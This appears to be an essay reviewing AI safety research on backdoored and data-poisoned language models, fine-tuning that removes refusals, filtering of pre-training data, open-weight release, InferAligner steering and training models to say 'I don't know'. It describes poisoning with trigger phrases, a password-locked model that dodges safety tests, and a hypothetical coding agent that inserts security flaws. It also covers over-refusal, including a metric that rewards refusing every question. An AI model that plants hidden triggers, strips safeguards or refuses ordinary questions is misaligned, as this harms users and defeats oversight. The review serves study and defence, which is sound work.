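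The models and tasks also differ greatly. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and chose between two labels in these tests, while Llama 2 had over 60 times as many and wrote whole answers. A backdoor links one rare string to one label, whereas refusal has to cover every harmful request, however someone words it. Harmful requests also look much like the ordinary ones that instruction datasets train a model to answer. Whether a behaviour survives fine-tuning may therefore depend on how narrow it is rather than whether it is harmful. If so, a protective rule tied to a rare password would probably survive as well as a backdoor does.

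A fair test would put both behaviours in one model and measure each before and after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Qi and colleagues built such a model by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a few nonsense words followed them. With the words, 63.3% of replies received the worst rating, compared with 4.2% without them, so the model would have passed a standard safety test. The researchers did not fine-tune it again to see which behaviour lasted.

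In separate experiments, raising the learning rate weakened backdoors in BERT and worsened the loss of safety in Llama 2. Together, these results suggest that someone who fine-tunes a chat model at a high learning rate to remove a suspected backdoor may also remove its refusals.

### Poisoned documents, larger models and agents

Weight poisoning requires an attacker who controls the released file. Users can guard against a tampered copy by checking that its digital fingerprint matches the publisher's, as Kurita and colleagues recommend. This doesn't help if the publisher trained on poisoned data without realising it.

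Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned data that would take. They pre-trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training data.

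These results suggest that large models are easier to poison than small ones, because a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to hide the same number of documents. Researchers had often assumed the opposite, because they thought an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. The results were similar in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

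They did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They call earlier evidence on persistence inconclusive. A 2024 study they cite, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but Hubinger's team had not planted the backdoors during pre-training.

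A backdoor in an agent could be worse than one that produces gibberish, which is easy to notice. A coding agent might work normally until it opened a file containing a certain company's name, then insert a security flaw. Souly and colleagues leave such backdoors to future work, along with the question of whether more complex behaviour takes more documents.

Detection is also harder in chat models than it was in BERT. A defender checking a two-label classifier knows what a successful trigger would do, but in a chat model the trigger could be any phrase or situation, and the hidden behaviour almost anything. Defenders do have one advantage against poisoning that they lacked against altered inputs. As Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

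### Safeguards that resist tampering

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so developers want safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning. Most attempts have failed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier methods and found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo them.

O'Brien and colleagues tried leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start. They used a keyword list to find documents that might bear on biological weapons. In the stricter version, they removed all of these, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the last stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what was left. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed topics and about as well as an unfiltered model on everything else.

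They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times more than models with earlier safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous subjects.

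This fits the results on backdoors and refusals. Brief fine-tuning seems to change how a model uses what it learned in pre-training more than the learning itself. It can restore an ability that safety training suppressed, but an ability the model never had must be taught from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a longer attack would cost little, since theirs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, because the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. A filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, which a person might supply or an agent might retrieve with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

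Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. When other groups removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up rudeness or compliance from almost any text, while technical facts come from a few documents. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen but can't make it refuse to write a threatening letter.

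### Should developers release the weights?

The strongest argument against releasing a model's weights is that the release can't be reversed. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it for everyone or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, copies of the flawed version stay in use, and nobody can monitor what people do with them. The potential harm grows with the model's abilities. A report listed under October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

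Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of a closed model, as Qi and colleagues showed by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a few examples. But OpenAI could have screened the data, tested the result or shut down the account, and nobody has those options with a downloaded copy of Llama 2.

The case for releasing weights rests on control and access. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. It also describes a model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves on a farmer's phone with no signal. Neither has an obvious commercial supplier. Safety research also depends on open weights. Li and colleagues could not have searched a model layer by layer for a backdoor if they could reach it only through a company's website.

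Open weights don't allow every kind of inspection, though. Users can't search the training data for 250 poisoned documents, for example, if it hasn't been released. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open-source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, while an "open-weight" model may come without them. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none met the data requirements of the standard open-source definition.

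The effect of releasing a model's weights also depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match earlier closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Public benchmarks may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

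On any of these estimates, a closed model that refuses dangerous requests delays misuse by months, unless developers of open models keep the same abilities out of their models. A few months can still be useful, for example to fix software before attackers have a tool that finds its flaws. A cassava classifier or a BERT-sized spam filter has little potential for misuse, so the case for releasing it is much easier to make.

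## Should safety and honesty be trained in or added when the model runs?

The two alignment papers, InferAligner and the Idk study, support different answers. InferAligner, which acts while the model runs, prevented more harmful answers than a small amount of safety training did, without reducing accuracy. In the Idk study, training a model to admit ignorance worked better than telling it to in the prompt. But InferAligner's safety comes from a model that had already been through safety training, and the Idk study's main measure can give a high score to a model that refuses every question.

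### How InferAligner works

Training-time alignment makes a model safe or honest by changing its parameters. Inference-time alignment changes the prompt or the activations while the model runs, without changing the parameters. InferAligner changes the activations by adding a steering vector, a direction that shifts the model's behaviour.

To find the vector, Wang and colleagues gave a model 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the last token of each. For layer l,

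v_l = (average of a_l over harmful prompts) − (average of a_l over harmless prompts),

where a_l is the layer's activations. They then rescaled v_l to a length of 1.

They did this for two models. One was the target, such as a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics. The other was Llama 2 Chat, which Meta built from the same base model and trained to refuse harmful requests. The target's own vector, s_l, acts as a gate:

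g_l = 1 if a_l(P) · s_l + b_l > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where P is the user's prompt. The product measures how far the prompt's activations point in the harmful direction, and b_l sets the cut-off. If the harmful prompts scored 6 on average and the harmless ones 2, the cut-off would be halfway, at 4. A new prompt that scored 5 would open the gate, and one that scored 3 would not.

When the gate opens, InferAligner adds Llama 2 Chat's vector, θ_l, at every token:

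x_l = x′_l + α · g_l · θ_l,

where x′_l is the original activation and α is the strength, usually 4. In the seven-billion-parameter model, this happens in 12 of the 32 layers. When the gate stays closed, the model runs exactly as it would have without InferAligner.

### What the tests measured

The table gives the results for the mathematics model. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates.

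| Version of the model | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 36.8% | 42.2% | 39.0% |
| Told in the prompt to put safety first | 7.5% | 4.2% | 39.3% |
| Fine-tuned with 100 safety examples added | 0.2% | 14.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuned from Llama 2 Chat | 0.7% | 2.6% | 36.8% |
| InferAligner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |

These figures come from the January 2024 version. The abstract of the EMNLP version, on the Anthology's *Linyang Li* page, contains the same main claims but no numbers.

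InferAligner did best, but a hundred examples is very little safety training. Llama 2 Chat had received far more, and the version built from it came close to InferAligner on safety. Both trained versions were over two percentage points less accurate at mathematics, and the medical models showed a similar loss. The finance models showed no such loss, and the one built from Llama 2 Chat was slightly more accurate than the untreated one.

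The safety test was also fairly easy for InferAligner. Its harmful prompts came from AdvBench, the same dataset as the 64 prompts used to make the vectors, and Wang and colleagues chose α using 40 of the test prompts. They also wrote a separate test of 100 harmful requests that combine text with an image. The result is more reassuring, because LLaVA, which had no safety training of its own, refused all of them under InferAligner.

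The larger gap is that Wang and colleagues did not test whether the gate wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking what dose of insulin could kill a patient. Their accuracy tests used exam questions and financial text, which they describe as clearly harmless, so the table would show the same results even if the gate blocked half of the requests that only sound dangerous.

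The gate may also respond to something other than harm. The harmful prompts were instructions, while the harmless ones were questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the two sets differed in form as well as content. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models represent a request's harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and their tendency to refuse mainly at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat formatting. InferAligner takes its vectors from that second position, so its gate may partly detect the model's tendency to refuse, and models sometimes refuse requests that they internally represent as harmless.

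### Where the safety comes from

InferAligner requires no training, but it depends on the safety training Meta gave Llama 2 Chat. When Wang and colleagues steered a target model with a vector taken from the target itself instead of from Llama 2 Chat, the attack success rate hardly fell. Subtracting the target's own vector did lower the rate, but the replies became vague or irrelevant.

They also describe a simpler version for cases where no safety-trained sibling exists. When the gate opens, the system returns a fixed refusal. They report a similar effect but give no figures, and they prefer the full method because its refusals include a reason. If the simple version does work as well, then most of the protection comes from detecting harmful requests, which a separate filter could also do, and the steering mainly makes the refusals more informative.

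InferAligner protects a model only while someone runs the extra step. A company that hosts a model can apply it to every request, and customers can't turn it off. Someone who downloads the model can leave the step out or even reverse it, since subtracting Llama 2 Chat's vector made the answers more harmful. Safety training at least comes with the weights, although fine-tuning that takes little compute can remove much of it.

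### How reliable is steering?

Later results have been less favourable to steering than InferAligner's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on Llama 2 Chat and a Qwen model, a vector's effect varied widely between inputs and was the opposite of the one intended on a significant portion of them.

Steering one behaviour can also change others. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models and measured the effects across nine areas of safety. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against made-up answers shifted the models' political views, sometimes to the right and sometimes to the left. Adding honesty at run time, as InferAligner adds harmlessness, could therefore have side effects on other behaviours.

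Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including ordinary prompting, on two Gemma 2 models. They used each method to bring a given concept into the models' answers, then measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. Any steering method that had a stronger effect than their main prompting method also did more damage.

One of the methods, DiffMean, builds its vector from a difference of averages, as InferAligner does. On the smaller model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.26 on a similar scale. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. When the prompts were in other languages, DiffMean's fluency loss more than doubled.

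These results don't contradict InferAligner's, which was not one of the 23 methods. The methods that Yang and colleagues tested alter every answer, while InferAligner alters only those that its gate flags, where a clumsy refusal does little harm. The gate is essential, because without one a refusal vector can make a model refuse everything. Earlier work had already shown this, so Siu and colleagues did not test adding the vector to every prompt. How much InferAligner reduces a model's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how often its gate flags harmless prompts, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

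### Training a model to say "I don't know"

In the Idk study, Cheng and colleagues first tested which questions Llama 2 Chat could reliably answer. They gave it each question in TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, ten times. If all ten answers were right, they labeled the question as known and used one of the model's correct answers as the training example. Otherwise, they labeled it as unknown and used a fixed statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

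They then compared several ways of using these examples:

- **Prompting** tells the model to reply "I don't know" when it doesn't know, with no training.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce the examples.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it on pairs of replies. For a known question, the right answer is marked as better than a refusal. For an unknown one, the refusal is marked as better than a wrong answer.
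- **Best-of-ten selection** has a fine-tuned model write ten replies, and a second model trained on such pairs picks one. It works partly at run time and needs ten times as much writing per question.
- **Confidence instructions** train the model on examples made with different cut-offs for "known". The user can then make it more or less cautious by putting a number in the prompt.

The table compares them with a model that refuses every question. That model's score equals the share of questions counted as unknown. Natural Questions is a set of real Google searches that the models were not trained on.

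| Method | Answered correctly (TriviaQA) | Rightly refused (TriviaQA) | Truthful rate (TriviaQA) | Truthful rate (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing everything | 0% | 54.95% | 54.95% | 75.35% |
| Prompting | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 61.47% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 69.92% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 66.51% |
| Best-of-ten selection | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 67.95% |
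| Confidence instructions | 27.36% | 48.55% | 75.91% | 72.30% |

Out of 100 TriviaQA questions, the model with supervised fine-tuning answered about 29 correctly and 6 incorrectly, so about 83% of its answers were right. It rightly refused 46 questions and wrongly refused 19 that it knew. The original model had known 45 of the 100 by the ten-out-of-ten standard, so fine-tuning made it withhold over 40% of what it reliably knew. DPO recovered most of the lost answers but led to fewer correct refusals.

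### What the truthful rate rewards

The truthful rate gives a correct refusal the same credit as a correct answer, so the easiest way to score well on hard questions is to refuse them. On Natural Questions, a model that refused everything would have scored higher than every method in the study. DPO had a lower truthful rate there than supervised fine-tuning, but it answered 20.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 15.9% for supervised fine-tuning, and many users would prefer it.

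The strict definition of "known", which requires ten correct answers out of ten, adds to this. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰. A refusal therefore earns credit with probability 1 − p¹⁰, and an answer earns it with probability p. These are equal when p is about 0.84, so to get the highest truthful rate, a model should refuse any question it has less than an 84% chance of getting right. That threshold might suit questions about drug doses, but it is too cautious for trivia questions.

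Cheng and colleagues found that the truthful rate rose as they made the definition of what the model knows stricter, and concluded that a strict definition helps the model tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Part of the rise is automatic, though, because more refusals count as correct under a stricter definition.

Ordinary accuracy scores have the opposite problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai and colleagues argued that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They proposed penalizing wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's probability of being right, p, is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

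AbstentionBench (June 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary details. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models worse at it on average. In the Idk study, larger models did do better, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat reached a truthful rate of 80.55% after supervised fine-tuning. But that model was trained specifically to refuse, and it knew more of the answers to begin with. Both 2025 papers predate the leading models of late 2026, so they are better evidence about how to test for honesty than about how honest current assistants are.

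### Why the two papers disagree

InferAligner and the Idk study disagree less than their main results suggest, because they tested different run-time methods. The Idk study compared training against prompting, while InferAligner tested both steering and prompting. In InferAligner's tests, prompts worked less well than safety training against direct harmful requests in all three subjects. Results against jailbreaks were mixed. In mathematics, 4.2% of jailbreaks succeeded with the better prompt, compared with 14.0% after training on 100 safety examples, but in finance 25.8% succeeded with the prompt, compared with 13.4% after training.

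Refusing harmful requests and refusing unknown questions also require different information. Whether a request is harmful depends mostly on the request, so one model's response to it can guide another's. But models differ in what they have learned, so a vector from Llama 2 Chat can't identify the questions a different model is unable to answer.

The Idk study has some evidence for this. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on labels made for Baichuan2, another model of the same size, Llama's correct answers fell from 28.57% to 8.85%, and it refused many more questions it knew the answers to. But the Baichuan2 labels also marked more questions as unknown, which would have encouraged refusal whichever model they came from.

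The methods' side effects are not comparable either. The Idk study counts wrongful refusals, and supervised fine-tuning produced many. InferAligner appeared to have no side effects, but only in tests where wrongful refusals were unlikely. Safety training can also cause wrongful refusals, as Cao, Yang and Zhao point out. They use steering for the opposite purpose from InferAligner, to make safety-trained models refuse fewer harmless requests.

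### Safety over long documents

Training can also fail to carry over to inputs unlike the training examples. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Li co-wrote, tested this with prompts averaging about 40,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Some prompts contained harmful material hidden in a long document, and others paired a harmless document with a harmful question about it.

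Researchers trained two models on different safety datasets, each mixed with ordinary long-document tasks, and measured how often each model chose the safe response from four options.

| Safety training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF (short texts) | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails (short texts) | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongSafety's questions without the long documents | 50.4% | 59.1% |
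| LongSafety in full | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The two existing short-text datasets barely helped. Huang and colleagues conclude that safety on long texts can't be achieved by combining short safety examples with general long-document training, but their figures support a weaker claim. The same questions without the documents produced over 60% of the improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from the kind of question, not the length. Choosing a safe option from a list is also easier than writing a safe answer.

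Another group's benchmark, also called *LongSafety* (2025), tested 16 models on open-ended questions about long texts. Most responded safely less than 55% of the time, and safety on short texts did not reliably predict safety on long ones. Wang and colleagues did not test InferAligner on documents of this length. Its gate would have to use the activations at the last token to detect one harmful passage among tens of thousands of tokens.

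### Combining the two approaches

Developers can combine steering and training. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a steered model as a teacher to train a second model, the student, to be safe. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student did not learn to over-refuse in this way. After training, the student needs no gate or extra step at run time because its safety is in the weights.

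Other researchers are still developing InferAligner's idea of using one model to make another safer. *ALIGNBEAM* has a specialist model and a small safety-trained model each predict the next token, then blends their predictions. The two models can come from different families and use different tokenizers, whereas InferAligner took its vectors from a model built on the same base model. As with InferAligner, whoever runs the specialist model can leave out the safety-trained one.
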